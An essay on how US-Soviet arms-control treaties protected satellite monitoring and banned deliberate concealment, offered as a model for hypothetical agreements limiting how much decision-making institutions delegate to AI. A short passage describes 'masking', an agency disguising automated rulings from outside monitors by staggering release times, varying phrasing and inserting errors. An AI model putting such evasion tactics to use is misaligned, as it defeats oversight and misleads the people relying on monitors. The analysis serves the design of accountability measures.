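# Arms-control protections for satellite monitoring as a model for monitoring automation

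## The 1972 bargain and the proposal to copy it

Arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the nuclear weapons that each side could deploy. From 1972 until February 2026, they also protected the tools each side used to check on the other, especially reconnaissance satellites. Each government promised to leave the other's satellites alone and not to hide treaty-limited weapons from them. The same promises might serve as a model for agreements that would limit how much authority organizations hand to artificial intelligence. No such agreement appears to exist, so any claim about one is an argument from precedent.

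### What the two governments agreed

The clauses date from 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country missile defences in only two areas, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, the land-based missiles that can reach the other superpower) and capped missile-carrying submarines and their launch tubes.

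Neither side would take the other's word for any of this. The obvious remedy was to send inspectors, but the Soviet Union refused to admit them. American officials complained about the refusal in what appear to be briefing notes from the month of the signing, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972). The dispute over inspections went back years. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, wrote that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests left underground explosions legal partly because negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a wider ban would need.

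By 1972, both governments had about a decade's practice in photographing each other from orbit. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history drawn from declassified American files, the first successful American mission flew in August 1960 under a programme called CORONA. An early CORONA satellite circled the Earth for roughly a day and then dropped its film in a capsule. Several more days could pass before analysts in Washington saw the pictures, which were coarse but covered an enormous area. From 1963 another type of satellite, GAMBIT, took close photographs of a few chosen sites. By 1968 American analysts trusted the coverage enough to write that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complex in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have photographed any that existed. Arms control depends on that sort of confidence, because checking a limit on weapons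 requires photographs that are good evidence of absence when they show none.

SALT I built on this. Each side agreed to monitor the other with its own equipment, not to interfere with the other's equipment, and not to deliberately conceal from it the weapons that the agreements limited. The negotiators called this equipment "national technical means of verification" (NTM), meaning a state's own remote monitoring tools, chiefly satellites, for checking another state's compliance. In its letter submitting the agreements to Nixon, the State Department (1972) gave interference with an orbiting satellite as an example of what the agreements prohibited. Moscow had its own reason to accept these terms. An American officer who wrote up the 1970 round of talks noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability".

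The phrase was deliberately vague. Neither government discussed its reconnaissance satellites in public, and the American intelligence agencies wanted to keep it that way. Yet Congress and the public could hardly trust a treaty without knowing that somebody could check it. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed solving this with an openly acknowledged satellite used only to verify arms agreements. His proposal failed, and both governments settled for the euphemism. The bargain thus protected each government's view of the other, but citizens had to rely on what officials told them about the evidence.

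### What satellites could and could not count

The Interim Agreement limited things that a satellite camera can find. A missile silo is large and does not move, and even CORONA's coarse pictures showed submarines. The State Department put the American force at 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet force at "about 1,618". The Soviet figure was an American estimate; the two sides did not exchange even a simple database of weapons until SALT II, the follow-on treaty of 1979. The agreement capped the United States at 44 modern submarines with 710 launch tubes, and the Soviet Union at 62 with 950. It left out bombers, which are also easy to see from above, so visibility alone did not decide what the negotiators limited.

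A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. This mattered in 1972 because the United States was equipping its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to strike several targets. According to an official Department of Defense history, SALT I limited neither MIRVs nor warheads. A side could therefore stay within its launcher quota and still multiply the number of targets it could hit.

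The two sides had discussed banning MIRVs. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, the Americans offered to prohibit testing and deployment, which can be observed from a distance, while the Soviets wanted to prohibit production and deployment but refused the inspections this would require. In an interview from the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a member of the American delegation partly blamed Washington, which had refused the delegation's request to add a production ban to its offer. The remaining proposal would have let the United States, which had already tested a MIRV, keep manufacturing it, and the delegate thought this was plainly unacceptable to Moscow. The two accounts can both be true, and what satellites could not see was probably one of several reasons why MIRVs were not banned.

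The people who ran the satellites worried that diplomats expected too much of satellite monitoring. The National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency in charge of the American programme, had a representative in the group that studied verification, and a fellow officer wrote in January 1971 that the representative needed to "temper the optimism" in that group. In August 1972 Major General Lew Allen of the same agency raised a problem that more photographs would not easily solve. The ABM Treaty left the Soviet Union free to build anti-aircraft missiles, so it might develop a forbidden interceptor and pass it off as one of those, since the two could look alike from above. Because appearance did not settle a missile's function, the United States had tried to judge it by how it was used. It had announced which conduct it would treat as testing in an anti-missile role, such as firing an air-defence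 missile in a test together with a re-entry vehicle, or sending it to an altitude that makes no sense against aircraft.

### Monitoring and verification

The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* follows the usage in which monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification involves a political-level judgement about whether a party complies. Woolf described both as parts of a longer process. The treaty's wording determines what monitors look for. Analysts use the images and signals to build a picture of the other side's forces, political leaders compare that picture with the wording, and if they see a breach, they must choose a response. She called the comparison essentially political because the evidence almost always leaves some doubt, and the wording often does too.

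The dispute over a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk shows that monitoring can succeed without settling whether a country has complied. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s, US monitoring detected one under construction that met neither condition. The Soviet Union argued that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, concluded that the radar did break the treaty but had questionable military significance. They also pointed out that the accusation was useful to the Reagan administration, which was defending its own missile-defence programme. Moscow eventually admitted the violation.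 No independent body had the power to rule on the matter. The treaties created commissions in which the two governments could talk, but each government judged the other's compliance for itself.

The American standard in the 1970s was "adequate" verification, meaning high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. No one expected to catch every violation. Monitoring could also discourage violations. Woolf observed that a government that wants to cheat under observation has to spend resources on concealment, perhaps by building special facilities, and may have less confidence in the resulting weapons.

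### Handing decisions to AI

Gradual disempowerment is a danger people see in AI that requires no malfunction or single disastrous event. Institutions hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, each time for a sensible reason such as cost or speed, and people slowly lose influence over the institutions that govern their lives. The argument is that ordinary people have influence over a government or company partly because it cannot run without them. Clerks can refuse an order, talk to a journalist, or notice that a rule has produced an absurd result and do something about it. An institution that runs mostly on software has less need to listen to such people and may eventually employ few of them.

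This may not happen, and there are reasonable objections to the worry that it will. Institutions can in principle take back what they have delegated, though this becomes harder once the experienced staff have left and competitors or budget offices have adjusted to the lower cost. Some people would also get a better answer from a quick, consistent system than from an overworked official. That is a good argument for automating some decisions, but it does not help anyone decide which ones a society would rather keep in human hands.

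One possible response is a delegation agreement, a hypothetical agreement that limits which decisions organizations may hand over to AI systems. For example, a benefits agency might promise that whenever someone appeals a refused claim, a human official will read the file and reach their own decision. The agency could use AI to translate documents, file them, or find the relevant regulation, but not to decide the appeal.

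Outsiders cannot easily check such a promise, and the agency has reasons to let it lapse. A careful official might need an hour for an appeal that software decides in seconds, and the claimant receives a similar letter either way. The promise could also lapse without anyone deciding to break it. If the system drafts each ruling for an official to approve, officials might read the file at first and later only glance at it. Senior managers could honestly keep repeating the promise in public long after it had stopped being true, so their assurances are weak evidence that it is being kept.

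Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gave a more general reason for outside checks. When monitoring is weak, parties have less to fear from cheating, are tempted to cheat early in case the others do, and are harder to stop if they cheat. Several agencies under the same budget pressure could end up in that position, each suspecting that its neighbours have quietly automated. But Baker was writing about agreements between states on the training of AI models. That training takes thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could count in a data centre much as they count missiles at a base. Appeal decisions are not physical objects, so a monitor (whoever checks compliance, here perhaps a claimants' association or an auditor) would have to work from the traces they leave.

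Those traces are called automation signatures, meaning outwardly observable patterns that suggest AI rather than people did a piece of work or took a decision. At the benefits agency, they might include rulings issued at a steady rate through the night, hundreds of letters with the same unusual turns of phrase, or a caseload that doubles while the number of appeals officers falls. None of these is proof, since officials may work late shifts and people also use standard letters. Collecting the patterns is monitoring, and deciding whether they amount to a broken promise is verification, which will involve the same sort of argument about words as the radar did. For example, the parties might disagree about whether a person "decided" an appeal if an official approved the system's draft after forty seconds. Podvig and Woolf found that many early disputes between the superpowers grew out of vague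 treaty language, and "decides" is vague. The drafters could borrow from the American approach to disguised interceptors and name in advance the conduct that will count against the agency, such as closing an appeal in less time than anyone needs to read the file. They could also follow the standard of adequate verification and aim to detect a shift across the whole caseload, without trying to catch every lapse by an individual official.

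All of this assumes that the signatures stay visible. An agency that knew what its critics were watching could hold back rulings that the system finished overnight and release them at irregular intervals during office hours. It could also have the software vary its phrasing from letter to letter, or add the occasional mistake that a hurried person might make. This is masking, which means altering or suppressing an automation signature in order to mislead a monitor. An agency that has always posted its letters in one batch at nine in the morning also hides when each ruling was ready, but this isn't masking, because it is done for the post room's convenience.

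In this example, the monitored agency controls nearly everything an outsider might want to see, and the claimants' association has no equivalent of satellites for observing it independently. The questions to settle are therefore whether a delegation agreement on the 1972 model can forbid masking, as SALT I forbade deliberate concealment, and whether it can guarantee outsiders a view of the agency in the first place.

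## The duty not to interfere with monitoring

In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each government promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites. The first two paragraphs cover the right to monitor and this duty, and the third bans deliberate concealment.

### The wording

Under paragraph 1, each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal" to assure itself that the other is complying. Although worded as an order, the clause in effect permitted each government to monitor the other without its consent. It did not list specific equipment, so either side could add new equipment without renegotiating the treaty. The clause also covered more than satellites. The Space Review describes how the United States collected signals from Soviet missile tests with ground stations near the Soviet border and with ships and aircraft along the missiles' path.

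The same paragraph requires each side to use its equipment in a manner "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". States control the airspace above their territory, so the United States could have claimed protection for a spy plane that stayed over international waters, but not for one that flew over the Soviet Union, such as the U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in 1960. The law on satellites was less settled in 1972, and the Americans worried that the clause might not cover them if Moscow later argued that photographing a country from orbit was illegal.

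To close this gap, American negotiators drafted a statement for the record that the article would require no changes in "current operating practices and procedures", and the Soviet delegation agreed not to comment on it. In February 1972 the Soviets changed their minds and said that if the Americans made the statement, they would reply that the article was adequate as written and needed no interpretation. American agencies then disagreed about what to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that current practices were legal, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement for the record, and the State Department and the CIA preferred no formal statement. An officer at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote in March that silence might let Moscow later challenge the satellites or American ground stations in other countries. The two governments signed the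 treaty without the statement.

Paragraph 2 prohibits each side from interfering with the other's monitoring equipment, as long as that equipment is "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". This condition carries over the limits of paragraph 1, so a satellite is protected only if it is checking compliance with this treaty and operating lawfully. The treaty does not define interference, but the word naturally covers acts against the monitor's own equipment, such as jamming its signals. Hiding a missile from a working camera would be concealment rather than interference.

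The clause restricts what the parties may do to satellites, but they may still own weapons that could destroy satellites. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, made this point. The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons from 1968 to 1971 and again, with the treaty in force, from 1976 to 1978. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter proposed that both countries give up the ability to destroy observation satellites. Negotiators met for three rounds in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement.

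The treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission of American and Soviet officials to handle complaints. Its tasks included considering "unintended interference" with monitoring equipment, so either side could raise a problem without first accusing the other of bad faith. A delegation agreement could use a similar channel, since a benefits agency might accidentally break an outsider's data-collection software by redesigning its website. But the commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this arrangement at a closed hearing, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said confidentiality had made the exchanges more candid, but admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. The government briefed several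 congressional committees on what the commission had settled, but the public had no comparable way to find out.

### From SALT I to New START

American officials were discussing "national means of verification" by May 1969, six months before the SALT talks opened, but the legal protection began in 1972. Some accounts trace national technical means back to the 1963 test ban, perhaps because the United States used its Vela satellites to watch for violations, though that treaty has no clause on verification.

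The *Interim Agreement*, the other half of SALT I, repeats the three paragraphs almost word for word in its Article V. Later treaties, not all of which took effect, kept the substance but adjusted the wording.

| Agreement | What it limited | In force |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | October 1972 to June 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | 1972 to 1977 |
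| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | From December 1990, in renewable five-year terms |
| SALT II (1979) | Long-range missiles and bombers | Never |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of shorter range | 1988 to 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty (1990) | Tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear forces | From 1992; Russia suspended participation in 2007 and left in 2023 |
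| START I (1991) | Long-range nuclear forces | December 1994 to December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Never |
| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear forces | February 2011 to February 2026 |

SALT II had some influence even though the Senate never voted on it. Carter and his successor, Ronald Reagan, both declared that they would do nothing to jeopardize the treaty while the Soviet Union abided by it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the most ambitious of these agreements, but the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists it as not in force, thirty years after it opened for signature.

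At least one version of the duty bound Washington and Moscow continuously from October 1972 to February 2026, because the treaties overlapped. After START I expired in December 2009, the INF Treaty kept a version in force for the fourteen months before New START began. This legal protection was limited, since each clause covers only the monitoring of its own treaty. Krepon, an arms control specialist at the Stimson Center, noticed how much depended on a few ageing agreements. As the Senate debated New START in 2010, he answered critics who thought its monitoring provisions too weak by arguing that shelving the treaty would leave the United States with no inspections and less legal protection for its satellites.

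### Why nobody defined national technical means

Neither these treaties nor their negotiating records define the equipment that the treaties protect. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), in a study for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the American government on space, explained why. The two governments wanted to protect their sources of sensitive information and methods of gathering it, and to stay free to choose among their tools and adopt new technology. They also hoped that a government tempted to cheat would hesitate if it did not know what the other could detect.

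The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they can guide interceptors, but an agreed statement attached to it exempted radars for tracking objects in space or "for use as national technical means of verification". Nobody had defined that last phrase, so a government could try to excuse a suspicious radar by calling it a verification tool. The Soviet Union used the other exemption, for space tracking, to defend its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

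The vagueness of "national technical means" also widened the protection. Orbiting cameras and satellites that intercept the signals of a missile test plainly qualify. Gleason and Riesbeck pointed out that there is a case for including others. Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of a launch, so they also observe test flights and reveal something about the missiles. GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions and can help check a test ban. Even a commercial communications satellite might count if it relays data from the monitoring stations of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In their account, the two governments were effectively barred from interfering with any of each other's military and intelligence satellites.

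*ASAT Arms Control* took the narrower view that the SALT agreements protected only systems used to verify those agreements, and not satellites supporting combat during hostilities. This reading is closer to the agreements' text, while the broader account describes how the governments behaved. A plausible reason for the difference is that each side kept secret which of its satellites played a part in verification, so it was safer for the other side not to jam any of them.

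### From espionage to accepted practice

In 1962 the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration to the United Nations that called satellite intelligence-gathering over foreign territory "incompatible with the objectives of mankind". The United States maintained that reconnaissance was a peaceful use of space because it was not aggressive. It also had a precedent, since President Dwight Eisenhower had not objected when the Soviet Union sent Sputnik, the first satellite, over American territory in 1957.

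The ABM Treaty did not settle which side was right. It never mentions satellites, and the Soviets had insisted on answering the American statement on existing practices. But a government that has agreed to let a rival check its compliance by satellite cannot easily object to the overflight as trespass. Gleason and Riesbeck concluded that Moscow accepted overflight for verification and may never have accepted it for general intelligence. Some Soviet officials kept objecting into the late 1970s. In 1979 a member of a Soviet legal institute argued that satellite observation became unlawful once it went beyond checking compliance with a treaty.

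The United States meanwhile kept its own satellites officially secret. In late 1970, shortly after a series of Soviet anti-satellite tests, French newspapers reported that somebody had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had no sign of any interference. The reports raised concern at NATO that SALT might not include a specific clause against interference, and the office responded by asking the CIA to remind American diplomats of the rules against discussing satellite reconnaissance. Carter first publicly acknowledged the photographic satellites in 1978, six years after the ABM Treaty began protecting them, when he was explaining their importance for monitoring arms agreements.

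### Jamming, dazzling and targeting

The most serious public accusation of interference dates from June 1984. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), the Soviet Union was jamming American satellites as they monitored Soviet missile tests. The foundation, a conservative think tank, relied on press reports and unnamed officials and used the story to argue for testing an American anti-satellite weapon.

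Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, partly confirmed the claim twelve days later. Andrews (1984), in *Defense Aide Confirms U.S. Satellites Jammed*, reported that Perle told a House committee there had been "activity of the kind that you suggest". Perle was a prominent critic of arms control with Moscow and had little reason to understate the case, yet he called it only "possible" that the jamming broke an agreement. The more damaging details came from unnamed sources, who said that the jamming had begun after September 1983 and happened only during missile flights, which suggested to them that it was deliberate.

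Perle was cautious because, he explained, the agreements forbid interference only with the collection of information relevant to their provisions, and Soviet concealment made this relevance hard to prove. The dates of the treaties made it harder still. The satellites were collecting telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, which helps analysts work out, among other things, how many warheads the missile carries. The telemetry was highly relevant to SALT II, but SALT II was not in force, and the Interim Agreement had expired in 1977. Only the ABM Treaty remained, and it had little to do with tests of offensive missiles. Even if every detail of the story was accurate, the Soviet Union may have broken a political commitment without violating a binding treaty.

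Dazzling is easier to classify. Someone who shines a laser at a satellite's camera can overwhelm the sensor for a few seconds without damaging it. Paragraph 2 does not require damage, so this is interference if the camera is checking a treaty limit. Proving it is harder, because an operator who loses a few images has to rule out a fault and then trace the light to its source. The operator's government may also prefer to keep quiet. Gleason and Riesbeck reported that the United States did not publicly attribute interference with its satellites, partly because doing so could reveal what its equipment was able to detect.

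Many satellites can both verify a treaty and help to aim weapons. A photograph that shows how many missile silos a country has also shows where they are. On the narrow reading, a satellite is protected when it verifies a treaty but not when it helps to aim weapons. Blinding its camera would stop both uses, which favoured restraint in peacetime. Gleason and Riesbeck thought this restraint might not last in a crisis, when a commander could argue that a satellite picking out targets for attack was no longer a means of verification. A benefits agency could make a similar argument under a delegation agreement if a claimants' association used its monitoring data in a lawsuit. The drafters would have to decide in advance whether other uses of the data forfeit the protection.

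### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each and provided for inspections, regular exchanges of data and a commission for disputes. Inspections had ceased during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and halted its data exchanges, and the United States responded in kind. Both governments then relied more heavily on their own equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that the United States used national technical means to judge that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. The treaty's expiry removed the legal protection from the main source of information the two sides still had.

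The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) warns about how the end of this duty affects early warning. While the duty was in force, a government whose warning satellite went blind had some reason to suspect a malfunction. Without the duty, analysts might be quicker to conclude that an attack was under way. The size of this effect is uncertain. A clause about satellites would hardly restrain a government planning a nuclear strike, and the treaty's text never named warning satellites. But the treaty gave both sides a reason to avoid small provocations, which reduced the number of unexplained failures that could cause panic.

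Some legal protection remains. New START was probably not the last treaty with a non-interference clause. Krepon noted that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the Arms Control Association says entered into force in December 1990, has one and renews automatically unless either side gives notice. Unless one government has since ended that treaty, the United States and Russia may not interfere with each other's monitoring of underground tests, though this does little to protect satellites that count missiles. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others in space. Many scholars think deliberate interference would breach it, but it has no defined procedure for disputes. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement requires each side to notify the other at once of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, but does not forbid the interference.

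The two governments had not agreed on a substitute by March 2026. Russia offered to keep observing the central limits for a year, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would respect the "central quantitative limitations" for as long as the United States did. That commitment covers the number of weapons but not satellites. Both countries may still refrain from interfering with satellites, because each has its own to lose. Gleason and Riesbeck expected such informal restraint to be weaker than a treaty, partly because military lawyers could no longer warn commanders that a planned operation would violate one.

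Gleason and Riesbeck also considered a separate agreement that would protect monitoring satellites without limiting any weapons. Both governments would only have to continue what they had done since the 1970s, so it might be easier to negotiate than a new arms treaty. But Gleason and Riesbeck thought it would be more likely to succeed if each side identified the satellites it wanted to protect, which would mean giving up some of the secrecy that had kept national technical means undefined for half a century.

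## The ban on deliberate concealment

A government can defeat its rival's satellites without interfering with them by putting a roof over whatever they are supposed to photograph. In paragraph 3 of the clause, each party therefore promises to avoid "deliberate concealment measures" that impede the other side's checks on compliance by satellite or other national technical means. Under the same paragraph, this promise "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

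### Three tests and an exemption

A measure breaks the rule only if it is deliberate, impedes verification, and hides something that bears on a provision of the agreement. The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, for example, so the Soviet Union could hide its tanks without breaking it.

A monitor can usually judge from its own evidence whether a measure impedes verification, because analysts know when they can no longer see something. Intent and relevance are harder to judge. A cover meant to keep snow out of a silo may look the same from orbit as one meant to hide the silo, and a monitor that cannot see under the cover will struggle to show that the agreement limits what is there.

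The exemption allowed each side to keep working indoors. Neither the clause nor the State Department's later report on compliance explains why the parties wanted it. A plausible reason is that both countries built weapons in factories and covered yards, where a strict reading of the ban might have made every roof a violation. Neither government would have wanted to rebuild its shipyards or let its rival watch it assemble a missile.

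The exemption did little to hinder monitors as long as the weapons eventually had to leave the building. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) later used this in its counting rules. A new submarine's launch tubes counted once the vessel began sea trials, and other weapons assembled indoors generally counted once they came out of the plant.

The word "current" narrowed the exemption to the methods each side was using in 1972, so a government could not rely on it as easily if it later found a new way to cover its work.

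### A net and some shelters

In July 1979, while the Senate was considering SALT II, the State Department published a report on both sides' compliance with SALT I. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the report with its hearing on the Standing Consultative Commission. The administration wanted the Senate to approve the new treaty, so it had little reason to exaggerate Soviet misconduct. But the report sets out Soviet complaints and American concessions as well as American complaints.

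The State Department reported that Soviet concealment around long-range weapons programmes increased substantially during 1974, but it did not describe the measures. None had yet prevented the United States from verifying compliance, so none clearly broke paragraph 3. American officials feared that the measures would prevent verification if the pattern kept expanding, and they raised the matter with the Soviet side. In early 1975, American analysts concluded that the concealment no longer appeared to be expanding, and the United States kept watching. The department did not claim that the Soviet Union had removed any existing concealment.

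A more specific case followed in early 1977, when the United States saw a large net over a silo that Soviet crews were converting at a missile test range. The Interim Agreement prohibited any significant increase in the dimensions of silos, and the Americans argued that a net could prevent them from checking this. The two sides had taken "significant" to mean more than 10 to 15 percent, so fairly small changes mattered. A larger silo can hold a larger missile, and according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has almost 52 percent more room inside.

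The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity. They may have meant that test silos fell outside the limits, or that the exemption covered conversion work, but the State Department did not report their reasoning. The Soviets later took the net down, though they did not concede a violation.

The most persistent Soviet complaint concerned the shelters over silos for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Between 1962 and 1972, American crews protected the silos from the weather with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973, they used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while they modernized the silos and hardened them against attack. Between four and twelve of these were in place at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

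The Soviet Union said that the shelters could be classed as deliberate concealment and should be removed. The United States answered that it intended them only to keep out the weather. The shelters would have been harder to defend under the exemption for current practices, because the large ones came into use a year after the two governments signed the agreement.

Both sides confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impeded verification, whatever the shelters were for. The United States then reduced the size of its shelters by almost half in early 1977. The Soviets complained that the smaller shelters still hindered their satellites. They had some reason to complain, since the new shelters were about twice the size of the largest one in use before 1973. The United States replied that it had always complied and needed to do nothing more.

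In November 1978 the Soviets objected again, more precisely. SALT II would cap the number of launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, so they needed to tell the silos of the Minuteman III, which carried multiple warheads, from those of the Minuteman II, which carried only one. They said the shelters made this harder. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, a month before the two leaders signed SALT II. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, told the Senate committee that this was the only "legitimate and real" concern the Soviets had raised with the Commission.

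In both of the last two cases, the accused government removed the cover without admitting to deliberate concealment. The intent test may have helped, because a government that claimed an innocent purpose could give way without admitting wrongdoing. The negotiations probably helped too. Both sides wanted a new treaty in those years and had little reason to endanger it over a net or a shelter.

### How SALT II tightened the rule

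Article XV of SALT II repeats paragraph 3 and adds several agreed interpretations, some of which plainly grew out of these disputes.

The first defines deliberate concealment as measures carried out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". The 1972 wording might have covered any intentional act that happened to block the view, such as putting up a shelter. Under the definition, the act has to be intended to obstruct verification. This was essentially the American position on the Minuteman shelters.

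But the parties dealt separately with silo shelters, the one practice they had argued about for years. "In addition to" the general obligation, which still depends on intent, neither side may use shelters over ICBM silos if they impede verification. This rule depends only on a shelter's effect, not on why it is there, so a shelter that hides nothing important would still be acceptable.

Under Article XV, the rule also covers testing. In particular, neither side may hide which missile goes with which launcher during a test. Under SALT II, if either side had tested one launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards the limit, except those used only for tests and training. A government that hid the connection during a few test flights could therefore have kept a whole class of launchers out of the count. A further understanding restricted the encryption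 of missile test data.

Under an agreed statement, the concealment rule also does not prevent either side from testing penetration aids, which are decoys and other devices that a missile carries to help its warheads get past missile defences. These tests look very much like concealment, because the devices may make the real warhead hard to pick out and could confuse a radar monitoring the test as well as one guiding an interceptor. The statement was probably a precaution, since without it one side could have treated the other's decoy tests as violations.

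Graybeal thought the United States had been wise not to define deliberate concealment in more detail. He argued that general wording is easier to use when challenging the other side, while a precise list encourages that side to design around it. Negotiating over a list could also reveal which signals American intelligence needed.

Naming forbidden conduct in advance can help a monitor, but Graybeal had seen a published exception give the other side an excuse. The American announcement of April 1972 about testing for missile defence covered radars as well as interceptors, but it exempted range safety and instrumentation, which means tracking a missile to keep a test safe or to measure its performance. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed what seemed to be a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, tracking ballistic missiles. When the Americans objected, the Soviets denied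 testing an air-defence radar for missile defence and pointed out that the treaty did not limit range safety or instrumentation. According to Graybeal, they also cited the American announcement, which he said "may have hurt us". The activity stopped soon after the complaint.

### When intent no longer has to be shown

The ban in New START (2010) no longer includes the word "deliberate." Article X of the treaty forbids concealment measures that impede verification by national technical means, and the monitor does not have to show why they were used.

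A rule about effects makes a complaint much easier to support, because the monitor only has to show that a measure blocks its view of something the treaty limits. The Americans could argue about the Minuteman shelters for years because the Soviets could not know their motives, so a good explanation of the shelters' purpose worked as a defence. Under a rule about effects, the Americans could still have disputed that the shelters blocked the view, but evidence about the weather would not have settled the matter.

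The change makes compliance harder for the monitored party, because honest accidents and ordinary maintenance can now break the rule. New START therefore had to specify which practices were allowed. Article X exempts cover and concealment practices at ICBM bases and the use of environmental shelters for strategic weapons. New START thus has a stricter general rule than SALT II but is more lenient about shelters. A likely reason is that its inspections and data exchanges made each side less dependent on an unobstructed view from above.

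Both versions require judgement, because parties will argue about motives if the rule has an intent test and about exceptions if it doesn't. Anyone drafting a ban on masking would face the same choice. The New START approach seems better suited to a monitor who cannot see how the other party makes decisions, provided the drafters know enough about ordinary practices to exempt the harmless ones.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

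The two governments set up the Commission in December 1972, and it first met in Geneva in May 1973. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. They met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The United States did so in early 1975, when it raised its first compliance complaints.

The Commission could discuss compliance and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about a puzzling object without calling it a violation. Either side could volunteer information to reassure the other. The ABM Treaty already let the Commission consider unintended interference with monitoring equipment, and SALT II would have added "unintended impeding of verification". The addition would have let the monitoring side raise the problem of covers put up for innocent reasons, which block the view but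 fall outside the ban on deliberate concealment.

On the American side, the president, not the commissioner, decided which complaints to make, after officials from several agencies had reviewed the intelligence and set out the options. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the senators that the Commission spent only a small fraction of its time on complaints. It spent most of its time on practical arrangements, such as how to dismantle a missile silo so that nobody could quickly put it back into use.

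Each side made roughly half of the complaints. Buchheim said that whenever Soviet conduct began to dominate the agenda, the Soviets would find something for the Americans to defend. In 1975, for example, they asked about 177 launchers for obsolete missiles that the United States had taken out of service by the end of 1966. Graybeal suspected that they knew the launchers were harmless and wanted to keep the number of complaints even. Such bargaining makes it hard to learn much from the number of complaints on either side.

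The Soviets also complained about publicity. American newspapers speculated about Soviet violations before the 1975 special session, and in March 1978 Moscow objected when Washington released a paper on SALT I compliance. But Graybeal said the negotiators had made clear that the privacy rule gave neither commissioner a veto over his own government, so Washington could have told the public more.

### The charge that violations drifted

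Critics thought the Commission let the Soviet Union break rules a little at a time. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1978 that Moscow would take "incremental advantage" of any relaxation it perceived in American surveillance. One of the foundation's main examples was the slow dismantling of old missile launchers.

Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union could deploy more than a certain number of missiles at sea only if it dismantled older launchers. Procedures the Commission worked out in 1974 gave it four months after each new submarine began sea trials to finish dismantling the older launchers. By early 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 launchers. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. They promised to catch up by 1 June and agreed to send no more of the new submarines on trials until they had done so.

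The State Department reported that the Soviets kept both promises. In 1979 the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, claimed that the work had taken until October. A CIA official told the senators there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Graybeal nonetheless called the delay a clear breach of the Commission's procedures, and the only violation he knew of. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking procedures meant to protect an agreement was not at least a technical breach of the agreement, and the CIA official said he was not a lawyer.

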